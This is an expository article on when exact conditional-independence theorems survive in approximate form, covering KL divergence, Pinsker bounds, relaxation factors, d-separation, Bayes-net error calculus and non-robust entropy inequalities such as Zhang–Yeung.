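# When exact conditional independence theorems fail in approximate form

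## How to measure a conditional independence that almost holds

Two random variables A and C are conditionally independent given a third variable B if, for someone who already knows B, learning A does not change the probabilities of C. For example, the readings of two thermometers in one room rise and fall together, but to someone who knows the true temperature, one reading gives no further information about the other. Three variables in this relation form a Markov chain, written A–B–C, with the conditioning variable in the middle.

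*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) lists causal discovery, graphical modelling, missing data and predictive fairness among the areas that need to measure or test conditional independence. Many theorems in such areas assume exact independence. Real thermometers, though, hang in the same draught, so their errors are slightly correlated. We then need a separate proof of whether a theorem's conclusion still holds approximately. Often it does, but sometimes it doesn't. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) calls this question the relaxation problem and studies it in databases, where programs extract constraints from the data and the constraints often hold only to a certain degree.

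Stating the question precisely requires a measure of how close the variables are to conditional independence and another of how close the theorem's conclusion is to holding. Most of these measures come from information theory.

### Entropy, information and two ways to compare distributions

The entropy of a variable X is its average surprise in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bit, and a uniformly random string of n bits has n bits. The mutual information of A and C is the amount by which their separate entropies exceed their joint entropy,

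I(A;C) = H(A) + H(C) − H(A,C),

and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Two fair coins that agree nine times in ten have a joint entropy of 1.47 bits, so they share 0.53 bit.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity with B already in hand:

I(A;C|B) = H(A,B) + H(B,C) − H(A,B,C) − H(B).

The conditional mutual information I(A;C|B) is the average number of bits that A adds about C when B is already known. If B is a classical random variable, as *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains* (2014) points out, it is the mutual information of A and C computed for each value of B and then averaged. Conditioning on B can lower or raise the mutual information. If A, B and C are copies of one fair coin toss, conditioning lowers it from 1 bit to 0. It rises from 0 to 1 bit if A and C are independent fair coin tosses and B records whether they agree.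 I(A;C|B) is zero exactly when A–B–C is a Markov chain, and an approximate Markov chain is a triple for which it is small.

Two further quantities compare whole distributions. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, also called relative entropy) is

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)/Q(x),

the expected number of bits of evidence against Q per sample from P. It is not symmetric. If P is a fair coin and Q a coin with 90% heads, D(P||Q) is 0.74 bit and D(Q||P) is 0.53. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite. Total variation distance is plainer. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, or half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x. For the two coins it is 0.4, and it never exceeds 1. Some papers leave out the half and some take natural logarithms, so constants in the literature differ by factors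 of 2 and of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

### The distance to the nearest Markov chain

Conditional mutual information looks like bookkeeping with entropies, but it is also a distance of a kind. Any joint distribution of the three variables factors as P(a,b)P(c|a,b). Strike out the a in the last factor and the result is an exact Markov chain,

M(a,b,c) = P(a,b)P(c|b).

The ratio of P to M is P(c|a,b)/P(c|b). The average of its logarithm under P is D(P||M). Expanding this average into entropies gives the formula for I(A;C|B), so I(A;C|B) = D(P||M).

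Some other exact chain might conceivably lie closer to P. Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, give a short proof that none does. Every exact chain has the form Q(b)Q(a|b)Q(c|b). Split log P/Q into log P/M plus log M/Q and average under P. The first part gives I(A;C|B). M is itself the product P(b)P(a|b)P(c|b), so the second part falls into three divergences, one for each factor:

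D(P||Q) = I(A;C|B) + D(P_B||Q_B) + D(P_A|B||Q_A|B) + D(P_C|B||Q_C|B),

where the last two are averages over the values of B. No divergence is negative, and all three vanish when Q = M. The conditional mutual information is therefore exactly the KL divergence from P to the nearest Markov chain.

M also has a practical meaning. Suppose C gets lost. Someone who still has B, and who knows how C usually depends on B, can draw a replacement from P(c|b), and the repaired triple then has distribution M. I(A;C|B) is thus the error of this recovery as well. Any other rule for drawing the replacement from B does worse, by the average divergence between P(c|b) and the rule. Sutter (2018), in *Approximate quantum Markov chains*, draws the conclusion: independence given B, recoverability of C from B and zero conditional information are equivalent when they hold exactly, and they remain equivalent when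 they hold approximately. A version in total variation exists too. Canonne, Kane and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, prove that if P is within ε of any exact chain, it is within 4ε of M, whatever the number of values the variables take. (For quantum states the three notions separate, and a state with little conditional information can be far from every exact chain.)

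A large I(A;C|B) rules out good recovery only by rules that read B without changing it. *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability* (2017) gives a classical counterexample for rules that may overwrite B. Let A be a random string of n bits, and let B and C each be, independently and with probability one half, either a copy of A or fresh random bits. Then I(A;C|B) is at least n/4 − log₂ 6, which grows without limit. But a recovery rule can sometimes move the contents of B into C and replace them with random bits. For long strings, this yields a triple in which every outcome has at least about half its true probability, so the KL error is about one bit or less.

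### From bits to probabilities and back

Most people who use a model care about probabilities of events, not about bits of evidence. Pinsker's inequality links the two. With D in bits,

total variation distance ≤ √(0.347 · D(P||Q)),

where 0.347 is (ln 2)/2. Take Q = M and the bound applies to conditional information. If I(A;C|B) is 0.01 bit, P is within about 0.059 of an exact Markov chain, so replacing P by that chain moves no event's probability by more than six percentage points. The number of values of A, B and C does not enter.

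Because the bound on the distance scales with the square root of the conditional information, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 requires conditional information below 0.0003 bit. Two fair coins that agree 55.9% of the time share 0.01 bit, and their joint distribution is 0.059 away from the product of its marginals, so the bound is nearly tight. Applying three such square-root bounds in succession, each with a constant near 1, would turn an error of 10⁻⁸ into one of 0.1.

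The opposite direction is worse because it depends on the size of the alphabet (the set of values a variable can take). Let A be a uniformly random string of 10,000 bits and B a constant. With probability 0.001, let C be a copy of A, and otherwise let C be an independent random string. Treating A and C as independent changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001, but their mutual information is about 10 bits. This is because a copy provides about 9,990 bits of evidence against independence, which contributes about 10 bits to the average when weighted by its probability of 0.001. With strings of ten million bits, the total variation distance would still be 0.001, but the mutual information would be about 10,000 bits.

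Canonne and colleagues state the general rule that if a distribution is within ε of an exact chain in total variation, its conditional mutual information is at most of the order of ε log(k/ε), where k is the number of possible pairs of values of A and C. This bound does not depend on the number of values B can take. *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) cites earlier continuity bounds for conditional entropy that are also independent of the size of the conditioning variable.

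These bounds depend on how much entropy can change when a distribution changes slightly. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) uses a form of the Fannes–Audenaert inequality for two distributions P and Q on k symbols. If the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| is at most δ, and δ is at most one half, their entropies differ by at most δ log(k − 1) + h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. *Universal proofs of entropic continuity bounds via majorization flow* (2019) shows that for any extensive entropy (roughly, one that adds up over independent systems) the best possible bound grows at least logarithmically with the number of symbols, so no proof can remove the logarithm of k. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) notes that on a countably infinite alphabet, total variation distance gives no informative bound on the difference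 of entropies. For example, spreading a millionth of the probability evenly over 2 to the power 10¹² new values adds a million bits of entropy.

For large alphabets, a small I(A;C|B) is a much stronger condition than a small total variation distance. A theorem with its premises in bits and its conclusion in total variation may therefore have a bound that does not depend on the alphabet size, while the bound in a theorem that goes from total variation to bits will usually get worse as the alphabet grows.

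### What can become of an exact theorem

Some theorems have the form "if these conditional independences hold exactly, so does that one". The approximate form of such a theorem allows each independence, including the concluded one, an error measured in bits.

The best outcome is a linear version with a universal constant: the error of the conclusion is at most a fixed number times the sum of the errors of the premises, whatever the alphabets. A simple case is the rule that if A is independent of the pair (C,D) given B, then A is independent of C given B. By the chain rule,

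I(A;C,D|B) = I(A;C|B) + I(A;D|B,C),

and since the last term is not negative, the constant is 1.

The factor may instead grow with the number of variables, n. Kenig and Suciu prove a factor of n²/4 for a broad class of database constraints. For every implication that follows from Shannon's basic inequalities, they prove a factor of (2ⁿ)!, which is about 2 × 10¹³ for four variables. This bound is probably very loose, since the largest factor they show to be necessary is 3. The factor may also grow with the size of the alphabet, as it does in the example of the 10,000-bit string.

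The relation can also be nonlinear. The conclusion's error still goes to zero with the premises' error, but more slowly, for example as the square root of the premises' error, so no constant multiple of the premises' error bounds the conclusion's error.

The last possibility is that there is no bound. The premises can be arbitrarily close to holding while the conclusion stays false by a fixed amount. A standard theorem is that if A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together, provided every combination of values has positive probability. If A, B and C are three copies of one fair coin toss, except that with probability 0.01 they are three separate tosses, then all eight combinations have positive probability. Each premise fails by only 0.015 bit, because once B or C is known, the other adds almost no information about A. The conclusion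 fails by 0.97 bit. As the probability of separate tosses approaches zero, the premises' errors vanish and the conclusion's error rises to one bit.

### Why failure needs a special cause

That example is less typical than it may seem. For fixed finite alphabets, a short argument shows that an exact implication nearly always has some approximate version.

A joint distribution of three coins is a list of eight non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, so it is compact, which means that every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The same is true for any fixed finite alphabets. Conditional mutual information is continuous on this set. It is a combination of four entropies, and *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* bounds its change explicitly by applying the Fannes–Audenaert inequality to each entropy and adding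 the four bounds.

Let f(P) be the total error of the premises for a distribution P and g(P) the error of the conclusion. Suppose both are continuous and the exact theorem holds, so that g(P) = 0 whenever f(P) = 0. Then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(P) < δ implies g(P) < ε. If this failed for some ε, there would be a sequence of distributions along which f tends to zero while g stays at least ε. Some subsequence would converge to a distribution P₀. By continuity, f(P₀) = 0 and g(P₀) ≥ ε, which contradicts the exact theorem.

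The argument doesn't determine how small δ has to be. It might be ε/2 or ε to the hundredth power, and might depend on the alphabet size. The argument still narrows the search for failures a good deal, because a failure can occur only where one of its steps doesn't hold.

The compactness argument works for a fixed alphabet but fails when alphabets can grow, because no single compact set then contains all the distributions. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, study implications whose conclusion is an inequality between entropies. Some of these implications hold for every distribution but fail for limits of entropy values. Since the compactness argument rules this out for a fixed alphabet, the distributions that approach such a limit must use larger and larger alphabets. Kenig and Suciu show that if an implication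 also holds for limits, then for every ε > 0 there is a factor λ, the same for all alphabets, such that the conclusion's error is at most λ times the premises' error plus ε times the joint entropy of all the variables. This bound can still grow with the alphabet, because the joint entropy can.

Conditional independence is hardest to check against data when the variables are continuous. With discrete variables the check is possible, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of values of B. Canonne and colleagues show that for two-valued A and C, telling exact conditional independence from a total variation distance of ε takes at least on the order of √n/ε² samples, where n is the number of values of B. With a continuous B, one can hide the value of A in digits of B too far down for any instrument to read. The altered B determines A, so A and C are conditionally independent given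 it, yet measurements of finite precision look the same as before. Sutherland settles a question about such tests that had been open and that some of the literature had answered wrongly. Suppose a sequence of tests has, for each conditionally independent distribution, a false alarm probability of at most α in the limit of large samples. Then for every δ > 0 there is a dependent distribution that the tests detect with limiting probability at most α + δ. Even with continuous variables, a limit of exact chains in total variation is again an exact chain, but without compactness this closedness does not guarantee a test that reliably detects every dependent distribution.

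An approximate version can also fail because it requires a linear rate, even when the alphabets are small. Kenig and Suciu take from earlier work a family of distributions on four binary variables for which the premises' total error shrinks like ε² and the conclusion's error only like ε. The compactness argument still applies, so the conclusion's error goes to zero, but no constant multiple of the premises' total error can bound it.

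In the three-coin example, the approximate version fails for yet another reason. Requiring all probabilities to be positive removes the boundary from the set of distributions and leaves a set that is not closed. The sequence of increasingly similar coins converges to three identical ones, a distribution with some zero probabilities, for which the exact theorem fails. Requiring instead that every probability be at least some fixed η > 0 would make the set closed and restore an approximate version, with a rate that depends on η.

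Finally, the conclusion itself may be discontinuous. The common part of two variables is the most informative variable that one can compute exactly from either of them alone. For two copies of a fair coin toss, it is the toss itself, which has 1 bit of entropy. If the copies disagree once in a million tosses, the common part drops to 0 bits, because the definition requires exact computation and no non-constant function of one copy always equals a function of the other. Work on natural latents (hidden variables that make the observed ones independent and that each observed variable reveals) typically concludes that there is a variable for which certain conditional independences hold. Such conclusions avoid this problem as long as the independences may hold approximately. If one also caps the number of values the new variable can take, the smallest achievable error is a continuous function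 of the distribution, and the compactness argument works.

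## Rules of inference that survive with a fixed constant

The example of the three nearly identical coins shows that a rule of inference can fail as soon as its premises hold only approximately. For most rules that derive one conditional independence from others, however, the error of the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors of the premises, whatever the variables' alphabets.

### Four rules and the identity behind them

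The literature on graphical models derives conditional independences mainly with four rules, which it calls the semigraphoid axioms. Kenig (2025), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, writes each of them as a relation between conditional mutual informations:

- Symmetry: if X is independent of Y given Z, then Y is independent of X given Z. The two errors are equal, I(Y;X|Z) = I(X;Y|Z).
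- Decomposition: if X is independent of the pair (Y,W) given Z, then X is independent of Y given Z. In errors, I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W|Z).
- Weak union: if X is independent of (Y,W) given Z, then X is independent of Y given W and Z. In errors, I(X;Y|W,Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W|Z).
- Contraction: if X is independent of Y given Z, and of W given Y and Z, then X is independent of (Y,W) given Z. In errors, I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z).

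The equation for contraction is the chain rule, which also gave decomposition. Swapping Y and W in the chain rule and dropping the nonnegative first term on the right gives weak union. All four rules therefore hold approximately with constant 1.

Weak union survives even though conditioning can raise mutual information. For example, if A and C are independent coin tosses and B records whether they agree, conditioning on B raises the mutual information between A and C from 0 to 1 bit. But the pair (B,C) determines A, so the premise that A is independent of (B,C) also fails by 1 bit, and the rule allows the conclusion to fail by as much.

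The rules also cover statements that one variable is a function of another, because these are a special case of conditional independence. Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026) point out in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* that a variable Y is independent of itself given X only if X determines Y. The error I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, measures how far Y is from being a function of X.

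### A derivation with its errors

Suppose three scribes copy a text in turn. A is the original, and B, C and D are the successive copies. If each scribe looked only at the latest version, A and D would be independent given B. But the second scribe sometimes glanced at the original, so I(A;C|B) = 0.01 bit, and the third sometimes consulted the older versions, so I(A,B;D|C) = 0.02 bit. How much information can A still add about D for someone who has B?

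1. By symmetry and weak union, I(A;D|B,C) ≤ I(A,B;D|C) = 0.02.
2. By contraction, I(A;C,D|B) = I(A;C|B) + I(A;D|B,C) ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.
3. By decomposition, I(A;D|B) ≤ I(A;C,D|B) ≤ 0.03.

The original adds at most 0.03 bit. Written out in full, the three steps amount to a single equation:

I(A;D|B) = I(A;C|B) + I(A,B;D|C) − I(B;D|C) − I(A;C|B,D).

This equation holds for every distribution of four variables. The two subtracted terms are never negative, so the conclusion's error cannot exceed the sum of the premises' errors. Setting both premises' errors to zero gives the exact theorem.

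Adding the errors in bits and converting to total variation distance only at the end gives a tighter bound. By Pinsker's inequality, a total error of 0.03 bit corresponds to a distance of at most 0.10. Converting the two premises first and adding the distances would give 0.14, and the gap widens with the number of premises. Even in bits, a constant of 1 does not keep a long derivation accurate. A hundred premises with an error of 0.01 bit each give a bound of one bit, which excludes nothing if the conclusion is about a single coin toss.

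### The relaxation problem

In the terms of Kenig and Suciu, an exact implication relaxes with factor λ if, for every distribution,

error of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the errors of the premises).

An inequality of this kind always implies the exact implication, because errors cannot be negative. The relaxation problem is to determine which exact implications, conversely, imply such an inequality, and how small λ can be. Where the inequality holds with a small λ, any method for deriving exact independences also derives approximate ones.

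There is no complete, finite list of rules to check. As Kenig recounts, Studený proved in 1990 that no finite set of rules yields all valid implications between conditional independences, and Li showed in 2023 that no algorithm can decide every case. Guo and colleagues give a complete criterion for implications with one premise and one conclusion, each of which may state that several groups of variables are mutually independent given another group. They call even this restricted question highly nontrivial.

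So many implications nevertheless relax for a general reason. The proof about the scribes used only inequalities that hold for every distribution, and it never needed a premise to be exactly zero. Any proof that combines such inequalities linearly bounds the error in its conclusion by a linear combination of the errors in its premises. A proof can fail to bound the error only at a step that relies on some quantity being exactly zero.

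Kenig and Suciu show that every implication that follows from Shannon's basic inequalities alone relaxes, because a proof of the safe kind must exist. Shannon's basic inequalities are that adding a variable never lowers the entropy and that conditional mutual information is never negative. For n variables, n + n(n − 1)2ⁿ⁻³ of them imply all the others, which makes 28 for four variables. If the entropies of all groups of variables are the coordinates of a point, the inequalities confine the point to a region with finitely many flat sides, and every error is a linear function of the coordinates. When an implication follows from these inequalities alone, the conclusion's error is zero wherever in this region the premises' errors are all zero. Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about systems of linear inequalities, then guarantees non-negative multipliers λ₁, λ₂, … such that, throughout the region,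 the conclusion's error is at most λ₁ times the first premise's error plus λ₂ times the second's, and so on.

The lemma does not bound the multipliers. Kenig and Suciu obtain them as solutions of linear equations whose coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1, and express each solution as a ratio of two determinants. They get their bound of (2ⁿ)! by counting the terms of a determinant.

For up to three variables, Shannon's inequalities describe all possible entropies except for some limiting cases, and every exact implication has a linear approximate version. With four or more variables, distributions satisfy further inequalities, and some exact implications that depend on them have no linear version. The rule in the three-coin example fails for a different reason. It requires all probabilities to be positive, which is not a condition on entropies.

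Factors greater than 1 arise when a proof needs the same premise several times. Kenig and Suciu give an example from earlier work. Let Z be a function of A and also a function of B. If A and B are independent given C, then C must determine Z, since Z is something that A and B share. If they are also independent given D, then D determines Z too. If, further, C and D are independent given E, then E determines Z by the same argument. Finally, if A is independent of E, then Z is a function of two independent variables, so it must be constant. The approximate version is

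H(Z) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E) + 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B).

The argument uses the premise "A determines Z" three times and the premise "B determines Z" twice, so their coefficients are 3 and 2. If each of the six premises fails by 0.01 bit, Z can have up to 0.09 bit of entropy. Kenig and Suciu checked with a program for entropy inequalities that neither coefficient can be lowered, even by 0.0001.

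### Premises that mention every variable

For particular kinds of premises the factor is far smaller than (2ⁿ)!. Saturated independences, which involve every variable in the distribution, are the kind that matters most for databases. For example, a table might have the columns course, teacher and textbook, with each teacher of a course appearing with each of its textbooks. In a row drawn at random, teacher and textbook are then independent given the course. Database theorists call this a multivalued dependency. In a functional dependency, some columns determine another, as when each course has only one teacher.

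Kenig and Suciu prove a factor of n²/4 for the database constraints they study, which falls to 1 if the conclusion is a functional dependency. The core of the proof is the case where all premises are saturated and the conclusion concerns two single variables, x and y, given a group Z, for which the factor is also 1.

The first step is to find a premise that bears on the conclusion. Consider a test distribution in which the variables in Z are constant and all the others are copies of one fair coin toss. The conclusion fails there because I(x;y|Z) is 1 bit, and since the implication is exact, some premise must fail too. Let this premise be that G and H are independent given K. It can fail in the test distribution only if K is contained in Z and G and H each contain a variable outside Z. Since the premise involves every variable and K contains neither x nor y, each of x and y must be in G or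 H.

If x is in G and y in H, decomposition and weak union give I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(G;H|K), and the proof is complete. If both are in G, choose a variable u that is in H but not in Z. By the chain rule,

I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(x;u,y|Z) = I(x;u|Z) + I(x;y|u,Z).

The chain rule also splits the premise's error I(G;H|K) into two parts. The first involves u and the members of H in Z, and is at least I(x;u|Z). The second involves the rest of H. Kenig and Suciu show that the second part and the other premises still exactly imply that x and y are independent given u and Z. The same argument therefore applies to I(x;y|u,Z), with one more variable in the condition. Eventually no variable is left to serve as u, and then x and y must be on opposite sides of the premise. The factor is 1 because no part of any premise enters the sum twice.

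A conclusion about two groups of a and b variables splits by the chain rule into a·b statements about pairs of single variables. Since a·b is at most n²/4, this gives the factor n²/4. Kenig later proved that a factor of 1 suffices even when only one of the two sides is a single variable. Only the smaller group then needs to be split, so the factor falls to the smaller of a and b, which is at most n/2, or 5 instead of 25 for ten variables. The same bound holds if all the premises are marginal, meaning that they assert independence without any condition.

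An implication from saturated independences and functional dependencies holds for all distributions if it holds for the test distributions, which have just two equally likely outcomes. For ten variables, there are 1,023 cases to check.

### Reading independences off a graph

Statisticians usually derive conditional independences from a graph instead of applying the rules by hand. In a Bayesian network, the variables are ordered, and each has arrows from some of the earlier ones, called its parents. The network represents the assumption that each variable is independent of the other earlier variables given its parents. In a standard example, the season influences both rain and sprinkler use, these two determine whether the pavement is wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The premises are that rain and sprinkler use are independent given the season, wetness is independent of the season given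 rain and sprinkler use, and slipperiness is independent of everything else given wetness.

The d-separation procedure finds all further independences that follow. Knowing a variable blocks every path through it, except where two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. Such a variable blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is known. If the known variables leave no open path between two groups, the groups are conditionally independent given those variables. In the example, knowing rain and sprinkler blocks every path from the season to the slippery pavement.

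Kenig, in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021), proved that every independence read off the graph holds approximately with factor 1, meaning that its error is at most the sum of the premises' errors. If the three premises fail by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 bit, the season gives at most 0.04 bit of information about slipperiness once rain and sprinkler are known. With 20 variables and an error of 0.001 bit for each, none of these independences fails by more than 0.02 bit. The 2025 paper simplifies the proof, which removes the last variable in the order and proceeds by induction. No smaller factor works in general, because when the premises are that X₁ is independent of each later variable given the variables in between, their errors add up exactly, by the chain rule, to the error of the conclusion that X₁ is independent of all the others together.

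The theorem requires the premises that define the network, one for each variable. For undirected graphs, also called Markov networks, whether there is any guarantee depends on the choice of premises. A separator is a set of variables whose removal cuts the graph into pieces, and the pieces should be independent given the separator. These independences are saturated, so the factor of at most n/2 applies to any that are derived by the four rules from others whose errors have been measured. However, the usual construction starts from pairs and leaves out the edge between two variables if they are independent given all the rest. Getting from pairs to separators requires the intersection rule, the one that fails for the three coins, and Kenig proves that no finite factor then exists, even among distributions with only positive probabilities. Learning an undirected graph by testing pairs in real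 data therefore gives no guarantee about the separators.

### Diagrams that carry an error

In alignment theory, John Wentworth and David Lorell study which variables in one agent's model of the world correspond to variables in another's. Their proofs chain together many conditional independences, none of which they expect to hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, therefore set up a calculus in which each line of a proof is a Bayesian network with an error attached. A distribution P satisfies a diagram to within ε if

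D(P || ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where the product is what P would be if the diagram were exactly right. Only the missing arrows restrict P. A distribution in which all the variables are independent satisfies every diagram, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, stress. They also use the diagram Y ← X → Y, with Y drawn twice, to state that X determines Y. Its error works out to H(Y|X), in agreement with the treatment of functions above.

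By the chain rule, the KL error of a diagram is the sum over all variables of the conditional mutual information between each variable and its earlier non-parents, given its parents. The KL error therefore equals the sum of the premises' errors in Kenig's theorem.

Some steps in the calculus add no error. The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ and the diagram X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ → X₄ represent the same product of probabilities, because P(x₁)P(x₂|x₁) = P(x₂)P(x₁|x₂). Their errors are equal, so a chain can start at any of its variables.

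The main rule for combining diagrams is the Frankenstein rule. It applies if P satisfies two diagrams over the same variables to within ε₁ and ε₂, and the variables can be ordered so that no arrow in either diagram points backwards. A new diagram can then take each variable's incoming arrows from either one, and P satisfies it to within ε₁ + ε₂. This holds because each diagram's error is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per variable, and the new error includes only one of the two terms for each variable. If the terms are known separately, the sum of those the new diagram uses can replace ε₁ + ε₂ as the bound.

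Contraction is a simple instance. The first diagram is X → Y → W, with error I(X;W|Y). The second has arrows from X and Y to W but no arrow between X and Y, with error I(X;Y). Taking Y's incoming arrows from the second diagram and W's from the first leaves only Y → W, with X on its own. X is then independent of the pair (Y,W) to within the sum of the two errors. The condition on the order is needed because without it one could combine diagrams in a way that amounts to the intersection rule.

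A similar rule holds for joint independence. If each of three dice Xᵢ shares at most εᵢ bits with the other two together, then their joint distribution is within ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ bits of full independence. The chain rule gives a slightly stronger bound, because the divergence from full independence equals I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃), which is at most ε₂ + ε₃. The numbering of the dice is arbitrary, so one can always omit the largest of the three errors.

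Under the factorization transfer rule, if a distribution Q satisfies a diagram exactly and D(P||Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the diagram to within ε. For three variables in a chain, this is the result that I(A;C|B) is the divergence from P to the nearest Markov chain. The general proof uses the same argument, that replacing Q's conditional probabilities with P's own never increases the divergence.

A general theorem about single diagrams followed from this rule in 2024. If every distribution that satisfies diagram G₁ exactly also satisfies G₂ exactly, then for every P the error of G₂ is at most that of G₁. To prove this, let Q be the product of P's conditional probabilities that G₁ prescribes. Q satisfies G₁ exactly and hence G₂, and its divergence from P is by definition the error of G₁. By the transfer rule, the error of G₂ is at most this divergence.

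The same idea gives a quick proof of Kenig's theorem on d-separation. The conclusion holds exactly in Q, so its error in P is at most the divergence between P and Q on the variables it involves. This is at most the divergence on all the variables, because ignoring variables cannot increase a divergence. Kenig's own proof is longer, but it also applies to any assignment of numbers to groups of variables that obeys Shannon's inequalities, even if no distribution has those numbers as its entropies.

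All of this assumes that the exact step is valid. The 2023 post originally included a rule that allowed reordering the variables within any group in which every two are joined by an arrow. The rule is wrong, as a later correction in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* notes. For instance, reordering A and B in Z → A → B gives Z → A ← B, a diagram in which Z and B are independent. Three copies of one fair coin toss satisfy the original diagram exactly but violate the new one by one bit. The rule is correct if no arrow enters the group from outside.

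## Implications that hold exactly but have no linear approximate version

An exact theorem that can be proved just by adding up Shannon's basic inequalities also holds for near-independence, with a fixed constant. With four or more variables, some exact theorems have no such proof, and for several of them no constant works. The best-studied examples involve an inequality that Aubrey Ingleton published in 1971 in work on matroids, an abstraction of linear independence.

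### Entropy vectors and the Ingleton inequality

The entropy vector of four variables A, B, C and D lists the entropies of their 15 non-empty subsets. A linear inequality on these entropies is called Shannon-type if it is a sum of positive multiples of Shannon's basic inequalities. In 1998 Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung found the first linear inequality that holds for every distribution but is not Shannon-type. Others followed, and in 2007 František Matúš proved that no finite list of valid linear inequalities for four variables implies all the others.

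Ingleton's inequality, written for entropies, is

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B).

Ingleton's inequality is easiest to understand when C and D share data W that can be computed from either one and accounts for all their mutual information. Each bit of W is missing from A, missing from B, or shared by both, so H(W) ≤ H(W|A) + H(W|B) + I(A;B). C and D still share any part of W that is missing from A once A is known, so H(W|A) ≤ I(C;D|A), and likewise for B. Ingleton's result was about subspaces of a vector space, where the intersection of two subspaces corresponds to W. The inequality therefore holds if, for example, all four variables are lists of parity checks on one random bit string.

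The Ingleton inequality fails for some distributions, because two variables can have mutual information without sharing any data that can be extracted from each. The inequality holds when the mutual information of C and D is extractable, but this condition is not necessary. *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality* (2026) identifies a natural class of pairs C and D whose mutual information appears to be far from extractable, yet for any A and B the inequality still holds up to an error on the order of the logarithm of the total entropy.

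### The Zhang–Yeung inequality

In 1997, a year before their unconditional inequality, Zhang and Yeung proved a conditional one. Whenever A and B are independent, both on their own and for someone who knows C, the other two variables satisfy

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

This is Ingleton's inequality without its last term, which is zero here. The obvious approximate version adds a penalty for violating the premises:

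I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + λ₁ I(A;B) + λ₂ I(A;B|C).

Researchers had conjectured that this holds for some constants λ₁ and λ₂. In *On essentially conditional information inequalities*, Kaced and Romashchenko (2011) proved that no such constants exist. They call a conditional inequality essentially conditional if adding multiples of its premises as a penalty cannot make it true for all distributions.

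The counterexample uses four binary variables and a small number ε. With probability 1 − ε, A and B are fair coin tosses, C is 0, and D is 1 unless A = 0 and B = 1. With probability ε, B is 0 and the other three variables are 1.

1. If C = 0, A and B are independent fair coins, and if C = 1, both are fixed. So I(A;B|C) is exactly zero.
2. If A = 0, C is always 0, and if A = 1, D is always 1. Either way one of the two is constant, so I(C;D|A) is zero. The same argument with B gives I(C;D|B) = 0.
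3. The rare case makes the combination A = 1, B = 0 slightly too frequent. It moves each of the four joint probabilities of A and B about ε/4 away from independence. Mutual information grows with the square of such a shift, so I(A;B) is about 0.72ε² bit.
4. D equals 1 about three quarters of the time, but always when C = 1. Seeing C = 1 therefore gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bit about D, and this happens with probability ε. So I(C;D) is about 0.415ε bit.

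The left side of the penalised inequality is 0.415ε and the right side is 0.72λ₁ε². For ε = 0.01, the premises fail by 0.00007 bit and the conclusion by 0.0041 bit, which is 58 times as much. For ε = 0.001, the factor is about 575. For any choice of λ₁, the inequality fails once ε is below roughly 0.5/λ₁.

Zhang and Yeung's method of proof shows why small errors matter so much. Kaced and Romashchenko use it to prove a related result, that Ingleton's inequality holds if A and B are independent given C and together determine C. The proof redraws A and B, independently of each other, from their distributions given C and D, and it needs A and B to still determine C. If values a and b occur together with c in the new distribution, each was possible with c in the original. Since A and B were independent given C, a and b could also occur together with c in the original, where each such pair comes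 with only one value of C. This step depends only on which combinations have positive probability. A change of one part in a billion can alter that, so the size of the errors in the premises does not control the result.

### A line and a parabola

With binary variables, the violation at least shrinks to zero along with the premises' errors, as the compactness argument requires. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities*, describe a second family in which the violation does not shrink to zero with those errors. Their construction uses a plane whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime q. C is a random non-vertical line, and A and B are points chosen independently at random on it. D is a random parabola that meets the line in exactly these points, or is tangent to it there if the points coincide.

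Given the line C, the two points A and B are independent by construction, so I(A;B|C) = 0. Given either point, the line carries no further information about the parabola D, so I(C;D|A) = I(C;D|B) = 0. The points are slightly dependent because they coincide with probability 1/q, more often than two independent points of the plane would, and this gives I(A;B) = (log₂ q)/q. The line and the parabola share almost a full bit, I(C;D) = 1 − 1/q, because a random line misses a given parabola about half the time, so knowing the parabola rules out about half of all lines.

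For q = 1,009, I(A;B) is 0.0099 bit and I(C;D) is 0.999 bit. For q near a million, I(A;B) is 0.00002 bit and I(C;D) is even closer to 1. The violation stays near one bit while the premises' errors vanish, so no function of those errors, linear or otherwise, can bound it. Because the line and the parabola meet in every draw, neither contains the shared bit as data of its own.

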